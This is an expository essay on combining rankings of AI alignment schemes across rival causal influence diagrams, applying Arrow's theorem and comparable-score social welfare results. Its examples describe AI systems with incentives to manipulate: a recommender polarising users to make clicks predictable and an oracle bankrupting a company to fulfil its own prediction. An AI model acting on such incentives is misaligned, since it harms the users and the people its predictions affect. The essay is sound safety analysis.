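# Comparable incentive scores across causal models as an answer to Arrow's theorem

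## Why rankings of alignment schemes conflict across causal models

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They have proposed many alignment schemes, which are ways of training an AI system or arranging its surroundings. One way to compare schemes is by the incentives they create, such as whether a system would gain by misleading its overseer or by changing the people it serves. Causal influence diagrams help identify these incentives by showing what causes what, with the system's decision and objective marked.

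People often don't know the causal structure in which an alignment scheme will operate, and the same schemes can rank in opposite orders under two plausible causal diagrams. Someone then has to combine the rankings, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of seemingly mild conditions. In 1970, Amartya Sen responded by letting the method use numbers as well as rankings, on scales that allow comparison between people. No published work appears to apply Sen's remedy to causal influence diagrams, so the case for it has to rely on results borrowed from welfare economics and elsewhere, each of which needs checking.

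### What a diagram can show about incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by arrows, where following the arrows never leads back to the same node. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it maximises, and structure nodes (often called chance nodes) for everything else. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent observes the variable at the start of the arrow before it chooses.

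In one example, a system picks posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. The user arrives with original opinions, and the system chooses posts using a model of those opinions. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by influencing the user's opinions. The designers want well-chosen posts, but they don't want the system to show polarising material in order to make the user's clicks more predictable.

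A structural causal influence model adds the numbers that the graph lacks. Every node except the decision has a function that computes its value from its parents and a random input. The random inputs are independent of one another, and the model specifies their probability distribution. The decision node gets its function only when the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing given what the agent observes. An optimal policy maximises the expected total of the utility nodes.

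With this in place Everitt and colleagues can define an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the system shows one post, but the user's opinions take the value they would have had if it had shown a different post, d. Write O for opinions and U for total utility. The system has an instrumental control incentive on O if, under every optimal policy,

E[U(O_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

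The choice of post affects the reward through the user's opinions. Suppose an apolitical post leaves the user moderate and earns a click with probability 0.30. Suppose also that a political post makes the user partisan, and that partisans click on it with probability 0.70, while moderates would click with probability 0.40. The political post is then optimal, with an expected reward of 0.70. If the user's opinions stayed where the apolitical post would have left them, the political post's expected reward would be only 0.40. Because the two values differ, there is an incentive to influence the user's opinions.

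That calculation needs the functions, but the paper's graphical test needs only the diagram. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. The theorem shows that at least one choice of functions produces the incentive when such a path exists, and that none does otherwise. In the recommender, only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such a path. The system would benefit from setting the original opinions if it could, but no arrow runs to them from the choice of posts.

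So a positive result means that an incentive is possible, but doesn't measure its size. If the partisan's click probability changes from 0.70 to 0.41, the graph stays the same and the test is still positive, but the gap, one possible numerical measure of incentive, shrinks from 0.30 to 0.01. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results will not help with the relative strength of different incentives. They also grant that the analyst must know the causal relationships, but add that many of these follow directly from how designers build the agent and its objective. That seems fair for arrows inside the system. It helps much less with arrows that run through users, overseers or markets, where most of the disagreement is likely to be.

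### Schemes edit the diagram; hypotheses supply it

In this language, an alignment scheme is a change to a diagram. The simplest kind changes the objective. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of the user's actual clicks. No path then runs from posts through influenced opinions to reward. This works only if the click model predicts what the original user would click, without absorbing changes of opinion from earlier posts. Training the model on posts offered one at a time might achieve this.

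A scheme can also remove an information link. In another of the paper's examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school, which depends partly on race. Every optimal predictor may then respond to race. Removing the predictor's access to the high school removes that incentive, but also some useful information about grades.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presents the better-known safety proposals of the time as causal influence diagrams. In reward modelling, an agent learns what to aim for from human feedback. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, it works alongside a human and infers the human's goals from the human's actions. The two proposals look alike in prose, but their diagrams differ in an important way. The reward depends directly on the human's preferences in the cooperative scheme,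 while in reward modelling the path from preferences to reward passes through the feedback data.

The 2019 paper contains two diagrams of ordinary supervised learning, in which a system earns reward when its answer matches a label. In the first, the label doesn't depend on the answer, so the system cannot increase its reward by influencing the world. In the second, the answer affects the label. For example, a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week may bankrupt the company and earn full reward for accuracy. The two diagrams have the same training objective but differ on a factual question, whether answers affect outcomes. A third diagram shows a fix, the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward for accuracy in a hypothetical world where nobody reads its answer. This removes the causal path from the actual world to the reward.

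A plausible diagram is a hypothesis about causal structure, and it plays the role of a voter in Arrow's theorem. The schemes are the candidates. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) illustrates why these roles need to be kept separate, using a diagram of a game in which a player throws two dice and adds the numbers. Suppose somebody throws two ones and records a score of twelve. The diagram is false if it is a theory of the game, but if it is a specification, the player has made a mistake. Plausible diagrams are theories and schemes are specifications, so evidence can count against a diagram in a way that it can't count against a scheme.

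*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) separates the environment from developers' choices in much the same way. It describes the environment with a causal influence diagram and lets developers choose a training strategy for it, including the objective and how data are sampled. The separation is not quite complete, since developers may also choose part of the training environment.

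The set of causal models treated as voters is also less clearly defined than an electorate. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that a modeller can merge variables, split them or leave some out, and still draw an accurate diagram. Two analysts who agree about the world may therefore draw different diagrams, and anyone counting diagrams as votes has to decide whether to count these as one vote or two.

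Two causal models can rank the same schemes in opposite orders, as two invented schemes for the recommender show. The first scheme rewards predicted clicks, using a click model trained on people who have never used the service. The second rewards real clicks, but only those within a five-minute session. If opinions change slowly and posts spread by sharing to people outside the service, the first scheme has a path from posts through changed opinions to the click model and the reward, and the second has none. If opinions instead shift within minutes and posts don't spread, only the second scheme has a path from posts through changed opinions to the reward. Both hypotheses are plausible, and the yes-or-no test for such a path is enough to make their rankings conflict.

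### A cycle of three schemes

The problem gets worse with three schemes and three diagrams. The scores below are invented. Each measures incentive strength, or how much the agent gains by influencing a variable it should leave alone, so lower is better. A table of these scores is called a score profile.

| | Scheme A | Scheme B | Scheme C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Diagram 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
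| Diagram 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |

Diagram 1 ranks the schemes A, B, C from best to worst, diagram 2 ranks them B, C, A, and diagram 3 ranks them C, A, B. If the majority of diagrams decides each pairwise comparison, A beats B (diagrams 1 and 3), B beats C (diagrams 1 and 2), and C beats A (diagrams 2 and 3). The majority relation is cyclic, so no scheme beats both of the others.

The Marquis de Condorcet found this pattern in voting in 1785. In practice, it means that the scheme a team adopts depends on the order of comparison, because the last scheme considered always wins. A team that compares A with B and then compares the winner with C will adopt C. If the team starts with B and C, it will adopt A, and if it starts with A and C, it will adopt B.

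Assigning probabilities to the diagrams doesn't help much if the method still uses only the orders. If each diagram's vote is weighted by its probability, the cycle in this table remains whenever all three probabilities are below one half. When one diagram's probability exceeds one half, the result is that diagram's order.

### Arrow's conditions, with diagrams for voters

Majority comparison is one aggregation rule, a function that turns every admissible profile into an overall ranking. Arrow considered all such rules. In his framework each voter supplies an ordering, which compares every pair of options, allows ties and contains no cycles. According to the theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), no rule for more than two options satisfies all five of these conditions: unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto, independence of irrelevant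 alternatives and non-dictatorship. The orderings need not come from people. List, in *Social Choice Theory*, points out that the result carries over to other kinds of orderings, but that its force in each case depends on how plausible the conditions are there. For diagrams, some of the five conditions are rather more plausible than others.

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to accept any combination of orderings. Three options have 13 possible orderings, counting ties, so three diagrams yield 2,197 combinations. Arrow imposed this condition because people choose a rule before they know which preferences it will have to combine. A safety team that fixes its method before analysing the schemes is in the same position. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected, in the case of moral criteria, that a criterion's ranking can't change the way a person's preferences can. Her objection also applies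 to a structural causal influence model, because the model's functions and probabilities determine the order of the schemes. But it is weaker for bare graphs, because one graph is compatible with many sets of functions and so, in general, with many orders.

The possible rankings might also be limited enough for majority comparison to work. Suppose the schemes line up along a single dimension, such as how much the overseer sees, and under each diagram they get steadily worse on either side of the best one. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority comparison then yields a proper ordering if the number of voters (here, diagrams) is odd. This pattern could well hold for variants of one scheme, but there is no obvious reason for it to hold for schemes that edit different parts of a diagram.

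The condition of social ordering requires the overall result to be an ordering too. A team that only wants to discard bad schemes could settle for dominance, which ranks one scheme above another only when it does better under every diagram. Dominance doesn't rank any pair in the table. Another relaxation keeps strict preference transitive but doesn't require ties to be. Allan Gibbard proved that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, this leaves only oligarchies, in which a fixed group decides the ranking when its members agree and each member holds a veto. A single diagram in the group could then stop scheme A from ranking above scheme B, even if A did far better under every other diagram. A very cautious team might accept that, though it would seldom reach a decision.

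Weak Pareto looks the safest of Arrow's five conditions. It ranks scheme A above scheme B if A has a weaker unwanted incentive under every diagram. List describes a known exception, spurious unanimity, in which agreement rests on beliefs that cannot all be true. For example, two men both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his own chance of winning. Rival diagrams also rest on incompatible beliefs, but the exception seems not to apply to them because they are hypotheses about the same quantity. If any of them is correct, A has the weaker incentive. The ranking could still be wrong if every diagram omits the same path.

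Independence of irrelevant alternatives is easier to doubt. It requires the overall order of A and B to depend only on how each diagram orders A and B, regardless of where C ranks. One argument for it is that rules which violate it invite strategic voting, but diagrams do not vote strategically, although the people who draw them might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that little has been written to justify the condition. Dropping it allows the Borda count, which gives points for each place in an ordering. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, each scheme in the table scores six. This replaces the cycle with a three-way tie, which is no more useful. Borda also makes the order of two schemes depend on which others the team included, which is an odd basis for a safety judgement.

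The remaining condition is non-dictatorship, which forbids a rule under which one diagram's strict preferences always prevail. Fairness justifies this condition when the voters are people, but diagrams are hypotheses and aren't owed fair treatment. If the evidence strongly favours one diagram, it is sensible to follow it. Non-dictatorship is justified only while several diagrams remain plausible, because a team that always follows one loses the information the others would have provided about the risk.

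Overall, the case for Arrow's conditions looks a little weaker for diagrams than for voters, mainly because of Hurley's point and the doubts about independence. But neither of these gives us a usable ranking of A, B and C from the diagrams' orders alone.

### Sen's proposal

In Sen's framework each voter supplies a number for every option, so here the rule would receive all the scores, including the fact that B's 9 under diagram 3 is far worse than anything else in the table. An invariance condition then limits how much of that information counts. If two profiles differ only in ways that carry no meaning, such as the choice of unit, the rule must return the same ranking for both. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds if each diagram's scores have their own arbitrary zero and unit. As List explains, comparability between scores is what avoids the impossibility, and the kind of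 comparison that makes sense determines which rules are available. If a point means the same under every diagram, the scores can be added, giving A 8, C 11 and B 12, and A comes first with the lowest total. If diagram 2 is instead measured in units a tenth of the size, its scores become 40, 10 and 30. The totals are then 44 for A, 21 for B and 38 for C, and B comes first. Only the unit has changed, so the ranking depends on whether anything fixes the exchange rate between one diagram's points and another's.

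## Theorems on interval scales: which rules become possible

Economists have worked out which rules satisfy Sen's invariance condition on several kinds of scale. Most of their results concern interval scales, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, whose zero and unit are arbitrary.

### Sen's social welfare functional

We write s(x, i) for the score of scheme x under diagram i. A social welfare functional is a function f that takes a whole table of these scores and returns one ordering of the schemes. It can rank the schemes using only the order of the scores under each diagram, as Arrow's rules do, or it can also use the sizes of the scores.

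In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) suggest that the scores could measure people's life expectancy or opportunities instead of their utilities, which makes the functional a general tool for decisions with several objectives. The theorems are about tables of numbers, so they also hold if diagrams replace people and incentive strengths replace utilities. Their conditions need a fresh defence, though, because economists chose them with people in mind. Unlike utility, an unwanted incentive is worse when its score is higher, so the person who is worst off corresponds to the diagram with the highest score.

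Arrow's independence condition has to change too. In the new version, if two tables differ only in their scores for C, the rule must order A and B the same way in both. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) point out in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* that this is weaker than Arrow's version, which required the same order even when two tables agree only on which of the two schemes does better under each diagram. Under the new version, a rule can use the size of the gap between A and B.

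A further condition, Pareto indifference, requires two schemes to tie if they have the same score under every diagram. Together with independence and an unrestricted domain, it implies that the rule applies one fixed ordering to lists of scores, regardless of which schemes the lists belong to. Blackorby and colleagues prove this by substitution. Suppose schemes X and Y have the lists u and v in one table. Since the rule accepts every table, there is another in which X and Y keep their lists and a third scheme, Z, also has the list u. X and Y keep their order because of independence, and X ties with Z because of Pareto indifference, so Z must rank against Y as X does. Repeating this step shows that u and v are ranked the same way for any pair of schemes in any table.

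This result, which economists call welfarism, narrows the question we can answer with a ranking of alignment schemes. A rule that uses only incentive strengths ignores the useful information a grade predictor loses when it can no longer use applicants' high schools. Pareto indifference is therefore reasonable for ranking incentives but not for deciding which scheme to adopt. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even without the Pareto conditions, a rule can combine utilities with other information only if utility levels are comparable.

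### Five kinds of scale

Each invariance condition specifies changes to the scores that must leave the ranking unchanged. In the table below, φ stands for any increasing function, a for any number and b for any positive number. A subscript i means that the function or number may differ between diagrams.

| Scale | Permitted change to a score s under diagram i | Comparisons that survive |
|---|---|---|
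| Ordinal, non-comparable | φ_i(s) | Order of schemes within a diagram |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | a_i + b_i·s | Also ratios of differences within a diagram |
| Cardinal, comparable units | a_i + b·s | Also differences across diagrams |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | φ(s) | Levels within and across diagrams |
| Cardinal, fully comparable | a + b·s | Levels and differences within and across diagrams |

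In the invented score table, B's 9 under diagram 3 is higher than C's 6 under diagram 1. That statement has no meaning unless levels are comparable, because shifting each diagram's zero separately could reverse it. B is six points worse than A under diagram 3, while A is three points worse than B under diagram 2. Comparing those two gaps requires comparable units but not a common zero.

The more changes to the scores a condition permits, the fewer rules satisfy it. A formula from d'Aspremont and Gevers gives a sense of how much information a rule can use under different conditions. Suppose three diagrams each score the same three schemes, and all nine scores differ. If only the order within each diagram counts, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 distinguishable patterns, and a rule must give the same ranking for all score tables that share a pattern. If levels are comparable across diagrams, the number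 of patterns rises to 9!, or 362,880.

### Why cardinal scores alone do not help

Cardinal scores carry more information than orderings, so it may seem odd that Arrow's impossibility survives when every diagram has its own zero and unit. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, set out the main step of Sen's 1970 result. Take any two schemes, which score p and q under some diagram, and choose any other pair of numbers, p′ and q′, that come in the same order. To turn the old scores into the new ones, multiply by

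b = (q′ − p′) / (q − p)

and then add a = p′ − b·p. The multiplier is positive because the order is the same, so the change is a permitted one. If p and q are equal, adding p′ − p is enough. Each diagram has its own a and b, so one can do this under all the diagrams at once.

For example, A and B score 3 and 9 under diagram 3. Dividing by 60 and adding 2.95 turns these into 3 and 3.1, so B's worst score now looks only slightly worse than A's score. Under diagram 2, A and B score 4 and 1. Multiplying by 133 and subtracting 132 turns these into 400 and 1, so A now looks far worse than B. Both changes are permitted, so the rule must still order the two schemes as it did before. It therefore can't use the size of the gaps, only the order of A and B under each diagram, which brings back Arrow's problem.

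The argument relies on independence, because the rescaling also changes C's scores and independence prevents that change from affecting the order of A and B. Two constants can match any two scores, but generally not three. Under diagram 3, the gap between A and B is six times the gap between C and A, and no change of zero or unit alters that ratio. So cardinal scores do contain extra information, but Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, quotes Sen's verdict that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons". Roberts explains that it takes at least three options to express the extra information, and independence excludes the third option when a rule orders the other two.

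d’Aspremont and Gevers reach the same result by a route that shows where the dictator comes from. A rule that satisfies weak Pareto and ignores separate changes of zero must follow some weighted total of the scores whenever those totals differ, and none of the weights can be negative. Now suppose diagram 1 favours A, the other diagrams favour B, and the weighted total favours A. Multiply the other diagrams' scores by a large enough number and the total will favour B, unless their weights are all zero. Since separate units are arbitrary, the ranking isn't allowed to change in this way. One diagram therefore has all the weight, and its strict preferences always prevail.

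Blackorby and Bossert show that no rule is left if a team also wants anonymity, which means that swapping scores between diagrams makes no difference.

### Comparable units lead to the sum

Adding up scores becomes a possible rule if a point means the same under every diagram. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that comparable units, weak Pareto and anonymity leave exactly one rule, which ranks the options by the sum of their scores. They adapted the proof from *Games Against Nature*, John Milnor's 1954 paper about choosing an action without knowing the state of the world. Milnor's problem resembles the problem of rival diagrams more than welfare economics does, since a diagram is also a hypothesis about the world.

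The proof begins with two schemes that have the same total. Say that their scores under the three diagrams are (0, 4, 2) and (3, 1, 2), which both add up to 6. Anonymity allows each list to be in any order, so sort them:

(0, 2, 4) and (1, 2, 3).

Next, subtract the smaller number in each position from both lists. These numbers are 0, 2 and 3. Subtracting the same amount from both schemes under one diagram only moves that diagram's zero, which the invariance condition permits. The result is

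(0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0).

Sorting again turns both lists into (0, 0, 1), so they tie. No step changed how the two schemes compare, so the original lists must tie too. With n diagrams, at most n rounds of sorting and subtracting reduce any two lists with equal totals to zeros.

Weak Pareto settles the ranking when totals differ. In the invented table, A's scores are (1, 4, 3), which total 8, and C's are (6, 3, 2), which total 11. Adding one point to each of A's scores gives (2, 5, 4), which has the same total as C, so the two tie. But A is better than (2, 5, 4) under every diagram, so A must rank above C. The proof doesn't multiply any scores, so Blackorby and colleagues derive the sum from a weaker condition, under which the ranking only has to stay the same when each diagram's zero point is shifted separately.

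Anonymity, like non-dictatorship, is harder to defend for diagrams than for people, because some diagrams may be more probable than others. Roberts reports that the rules that remain without anonymity are weighted sums. If the weights are the diagrams' probabilities, the weighted sum is the expected incentive strength, which is an appealing quantity to minimise.

However, the theorem doesn't supply the weights, and changing a weight has the same effect as changing a unit. A team that considers diagram 2 ten times as probable as each of the others will get the same totals as a team that weights the diagrams equally but has measured diagram 2 in units a tenth of the size. Both teams rank B first, one because of its probability judgment and the other because of a mistake with units, and someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell which team had made the mistake.

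Accepting the sum means accepting that the spread of scores is irrelevant. Blackorby and colleagues show this with a condition they call incremental equity, which requires a change of a given size to matter equally, whoever it happens to. Together with weak Pareto, it characterises the sum without any invariance condition. For diagrams, it means that points can move from one diagram to another without changing the overall value, so B's (2, 1, 9) is exactly as good as (4, 4, 4). A safety team may well think the 9 makes B much worse.

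One response is to add up a function g(s) that rises faster at high scores. Blackorby and colleagues show that this requires comparable units for g(s) instead of s, and they doubt that anyone could justify that assumption for a nonlinear g. That assumption might be easier to justify in alignment than in welfare economics. If g(s) estimated the harm that an incentive of strength s would cause, the harm could have a common unit even if the incentive did not. But the team would then need that estimate under every diagram.

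### Comparable levels lead to rank positions

A team might instead know only that a score under one diagram is higher than a score under another, not by how much. Taking the square root of every score in the table then loses no meaningful information, but it changes the order of the sums. The totals become 4.73 for A, 5.41 for B and 5.60 for C, and B moves ahead of C. The team therefore cannot use the sum on this scale.

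Gevers (1979) and Roberts (1980) are the sources of the main result. In Blackorby and Bossert's version, anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity and comparable levels leave only rules that rank schemes by the score at one fixed position in each scheme's sorted list. Continuity means that small changes in the scores can't cause sudden jumps in the ranking. With three diagrams there are three such rules, which use a scheme's highest, middle or lowest score.

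The three rules disagree about the invented table. Sorted from worst to best, A scores (4, 3, 1), B scores (9, 2, 1) and C scores (6, 3, 2). The worst-case rule ranks the schemes A, C, B. The middle-score rule ranks B first, with A and C tied behind it, and the lowest-score rule ranks A and B equally, ahead of C. So B is last under the worst-case rule and first under the middle-score rule, and comparable levels give no reason to prefer either rule.

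Some further condition has to settle the matter, and minimal equity is a weak one. Take pairs of schemes whose scores differ under only two diagrams, where both of one scheme's scores lie between the other's. In at least one such case, the scheme with the less extreme scores must rank at least as high. This excludes the lowest-score rule but not the middle one. Roberts describes a stronger condition, which gives people with lower utility at least as much weight as people with higher utility. He credits Peter Hammond and Steven Strasnick with showing that it leaves only the worst-case rule. In a theory of justice, the argument for that condition is concern for the people who have least. For diagrams, the argument has to be caution, since a hypothesis that predicts a strong incentive doesn't by itself make anyone worse off. That seems a good argument if a single severe failure would be irreversible,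 and a weaker one if the team can detect a failure and try another scheme.

The worst-case rule also ignores useful information. Suppose another scheme scored 4 under every diagram. The rule would rank it equal to A, whose scores are (1, 4, 3), although A is never worse and is better under two of the three diagrams. A rule called leximin fixes this by comparing the second-worst scores when the worst scores are equal, and so on, so A ranks higher. But leximin is not continuous. If the other scheme's scores fell from 4 to 3.99, it would immediately rank above A, despite A's much better scores under diagrams 1 and 3.

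### What both kinds of comparison allow

On a fully comparable scale, a team can compare both levels and differences across diagrams. Adding a condition called separability severely limits the possible rules. It requires that if two schemes have the same score under some diagram, that score must not affect their order. The sum satisfies this condition because equal amounts cancel, but the worst-case rule violates it. Suppose scheme F scores 0 and 5 under the first two diagrams, and scheme G scores 3 under both. If both schemes score 0 under diagram 3, they tie under the worst-case rule. If both score 10 there, the rule ranks G higher. Leximin ranks G higher in both cases.

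In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Gevers combined separability with full comparability, anonymity, minimal equity and strong Pareto, which puts one scheme above another if it is better under at least one diagram and worse under none. They proved that with three or more individuals (here, diagrams), only two types of rule can meet all these conditions. One is leximin, and the other ranks schemes by their sum whenever the totals differ but may break ties in its own way. Replacing minimal equity with continuity rules out leximin and leaves exactly the sum, a theorem that Blackorby and Bossert credit to Eric Maskin.

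In the invented table, the sum gives the order A, C, B, and so does leximin, which compares the worst scores of 4, 6 and 9. If the scores were fully comparable and the other conditions held, a team could adopt A without choosing between the two rules. But the rules can disagree, as they do when F and G both score 0 under diagram 3. F then has the lower total and G has the better worst case, so someone has to choose between the rules.

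Much here depends on separability, which is open to question. D’Aspremont and Gevers describe a large family of rules that becomes available without it. Each rule starts from a set of possible weightings and ranks each scheme by its worst weighted average across the set. If the weights are probabilities, the set can represent uncertainty about the diagrams' probabilities. Suppose a team is sure only that each diagram has a probability of at least a quarter. The least favourable probabilities then put one half on a scheme's worst diagram and a quarter on each of the others. The resulting averages are 3 for A, 4.25 for C and 5.25 for B, so the order is again A, C, B.

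These rules violate separability. With the same set of probabilities, G beats F 2.25 to 2.5 if both score 0 under diagram 3, but F beats G 6.25 to 6.5 if both score 10 there. Diagram 3 is then the worst for both schemes and gets the extra probability, so F's weakness under diagram 2 counts for less. A cautious person could defend that reversal, so separability is a substantive assumption for diagrams. d'Aspremont and Gevers call the number of rules in the family "an embarrassment of riches" and respond by adding conditions.

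Roberts argues that even full comparability leaves out important information. Adding the same amount to everyone's utility doesn't change any comparison, so a rule can't distinguish a poor society from a rich one. For the same reason, a rule for alignment schemes can't contain a safety threshold such as "reject any scheme that scores above 8", because a score of 8 could equally be written as 80 or 3.

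Roberts also shows that caution can't grow as the spread of scores increases. In his example, reversed here so that lower scores are better, (10, 10) is judged exactly as good as (12, 6). Because the unit is arbitrary, (10, 10) must also be exactly as good as (11, 8), which halves the distances from 10, and (14, 2), which doubles them. A team that accepts two extra points under one diagram in return for four fewer under another must therefore accept the same rate of exchange for far more extreme scores. Blackorby and Bossert describe a family of rules, the Kolm-Pollak rules, that avoid this by adding up exponentials of the scores, so that high scores weigh more and more heavily. These rules require a unit of fixed size, not merely one that is the same for every diagram.

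### How the example responds to rescaling

The invented table shows what each rule depends on. Each row below makes one change to the original scores.

| Change to the scores | Order by sum | Order by worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| Diagram 2 multiplied by 10 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 5 added under diagram 1 | A, C, B | A, B, C |
| Square root of every score | A, B, C | A, C, B |

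Multiplying the scores under diagram 2 by 10 changes the order under both rules, because it changes both the differences between diagrams and the levels. Adding 5 to the scores under diagram 1 raises every total by the same amount, so the sums keep their order. But it also raises C's score there from 6 to 11, above B's worst score of 9, so C drops to last place in the worst-case order. Taking the square root of every score preserves every comparison of levels, and so the worst-case order, but it shrinks B's 9 enough to bring B's total below C's.

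A team could easily change the zero separately in each diagram by accident, for example by reporting how much stronger or weaker each incentive is than under the system currently in use. This subtracts the current system's score, which will usually differ between diagrams. Summing these differences gives the same order as summing the incentives themselves, but the worst-case rule may give a different order. The sum is therefore safer for people who trust their units but don't know where zero should be. The worst-case rule suits people who can put scores from different diagrams in one order but can't measure the distances between them.

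### Whether comparability is necessary

Comparability is enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Arrow and Sen suggested early on that it was also necessary, and Baccelli asks whether they were right. Most social choice theorists now think it isn't, because giving up independence also works, as the Borda count shows. Another rule, relative utilitarianism, rescales each individual's scores to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, so it requires cardinal scores but not comparability. Like the Borda count, it violates independence, because an option's rescaled score depends on the other options.

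Baccelli accepts these examples but thinks that theorists have drawn the wrong lesson from them. Even on a non-comparable cardinal scale, some quantities stay the same whatever zero and unit each individual has. In diagram 3 of the invented table, the gap between A and B is six times the gap between C and A. In diagram 1, the gap between B and C is four times the gap between A and B. No permitted change affects either ratio, so we can compare them across diagrams and say that six is more than four. Relative utilitarianism uses ratios of this kind, while the Borda count compares places in an ordering. On Baccelli's account, dropping independence helps because it allows such comparisons. He therefore revises the old claim to say that an acceptable rule must compare something across individuals, though not necessarily welfare.

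Marc Fleurbaey and Hammond had already considered such a claim and doubted that it was very profound, because even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that the claim connects escapes from Arrow's theorem that otherwise look unrelated. One of these is multiplying scores on a scale with a true zero, which neither requires comparable units nor violates independence.

Baccelli's version seems more helpful for alignment schemes because it shows what a team would still have to defend. The Borda count treats every step down an ordering as equally important, but under diagram 3 the step from C to A is one point and the step from A to B is six. Anyone who uses the count has to explain why those steps should matter equally, which is at least as hard as defending a common unit.

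Giving up independence also causes more trouble here than in an election. A ballot has a fixed list of candidates, whereas researchers keep proposing new alignment schemes. d'Aspremont and Gevers warn that without some form of independence, specifying exactly which options belong in the set would always be a problem. Suppose someone proposes a scheme D, which scores 1.5 under diagram 1 and 10 under each of the others. D is worse than A under every diagram, so nobody who had A would adopt it. Yet adding D turns the Borda count's three-way tie into a win for A, with nine points to eight each for B and C, because D takes second place under diagram 1 and pushes B and C down.

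## Theorems on ratio scales: what a true zero adds

Unlike the Borda count, multiplying scores doesn't let a new scheme change the ranking of existing ones, because each scheme's product depends only on its own scores. It also works without a common unit, but it needs a ratio scale, on which zero means none of the quantity. Length has such a scale, so twenty metres is twice ten metres, and the ratio is the same in feet. Celsius is not a ratio scale, since 20°C and 10°C convert to 68°F and 50°F, and 68 is not twice 50. Incentive strength seems to have a true zero, since an agent that gains nothing by influencing a variable has no incentive to influence it.

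### Ratios survive separate units

If each diagram has a true zero but its own unit, its scores can only be changed by multiplying them all by the same positive number. The argument that cardinal scores alone don't help relied on adding a number as well as multiplying. Multiplication alone can turn A's 3 and B's 9 under diagram 3 into 1 and 3, or 30 and 90, but B's score will always be three times A's. A rule can use this ratio without looking at a third scheme, so independence doesn't exclude it.

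Ratios have no units, so a rule can also combine them across diagrams. A's score is half of B's under diagram 1, four times B's under diagram 2 and a third of B's under diagram 3. Multiplying these ratios gives ½ × 4 × ⅓ = ⅔, which is below 1, and lower scores are better, so A is better overall. Multiplying each scheme's scores together gives the same ranking, with a product of 12 for A and 18 for B.

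Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, identify all the continuous rules that meet the invariance condition for separate units. If every score is above zero and the rule satisfies weak Pareto, it must rank schemes by a weighted product,

s(x, 1)^w₁ × s(x, 2)^w₂ × … × s(x, n)^wₙ,

where no weight is negative and at least one is positive. The options shrink when scores can be zero or negative.

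| Scores allowed | Continuous rules with weak Pareto | Continuous rules with strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero only | Weighted products | Weighted products with every weight positive |
| Zero and above | Weighted products | None |
| Either sign | One diagram decides everything | None |

A true zero makes dictatorship avoidable but doesn't rule it out. Even in the first row, weak Pareto permits a dictator, because one diagram could have all the weight.

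For positive scores, logarithms link this theorem to the one about sums. Changing a diagram's unit multiplies its scores by a constant, which adds a constant to their logarithms. Each diagram's zero can therefore shift separately on the logarithmic scale, and d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that a rule unaffected by such shifts follows a weighted total. A weighted total of the logarithms gives the same order as a weighted product of the scores.

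If a team adds anonymity, the weights are equal, and the earlier proof works with division in place of subtraction. For example, the lists (1, 4, 3) and (2, 6, 1) both have a product of 12. Sorting them gives (1, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 6). Dividing both lists by the smaller number in each position, which only changes units, gives (1, 1.5, 1) and (1, 1, 1.5). These lists contain the same numbers in a different order, so the two schemes tie.

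Weymark and Tsui write about utility, where more is better. Their theorem carries over to unwanted incentives if we order schemes from least to most dangerous. Under weak Pareto, one scheme then ranks as more dangerous than another if it scores higher under every diagram. Continuity and the invariance condition don't depend on which end of the ordering is better. So the results in the table still hold, and the best scheme is the one with the lowest product.

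The reversal does change how cautious the rule is. For a given total, a product is highest when the numbers are equal, so the product rule favours equality in welfare economics, where higher is better, but favours extremes when lower is better. B's scores of (2, 1, 9) and a scheme with (4, 4, 4) have the same total, but their products are 18 and 64, so the rule ranks B well ahead. Without a common unit we can't say that B's scores are more spread out, but we can still worry that, under the plain product, cutting an incentive to a hundredth of its size under one diagram makes up for a hundredfold increase under another, however strong the second incentive was to begin with.

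### Products in the invented table

The products for A, B and C are 12, 18 and 36, so the order is A, B, C. Multiplying the scores under diagram 2 by 10 changes the products to 120, 180 and 360 but keeps the order the same, as would any change of unit. When the scores were added instead, the same change moved B from last place to first.

Products also keep mistakes about units separate from judgments about probability, whereas sums mix the two. In a weighted product, a change of unit multiplies every scheme's result by the same number, so only the weights can affect the order. If a team gives diagram 2 twice the weight of the others, the products become 48, 18 and 108, and B comes first. Any disagreement with that ranking is therefore about the weight. But if the weights are probabilities, the team is minimising the expected logarithm of incentive strength, which is harder to justify than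 minimising its expected value.

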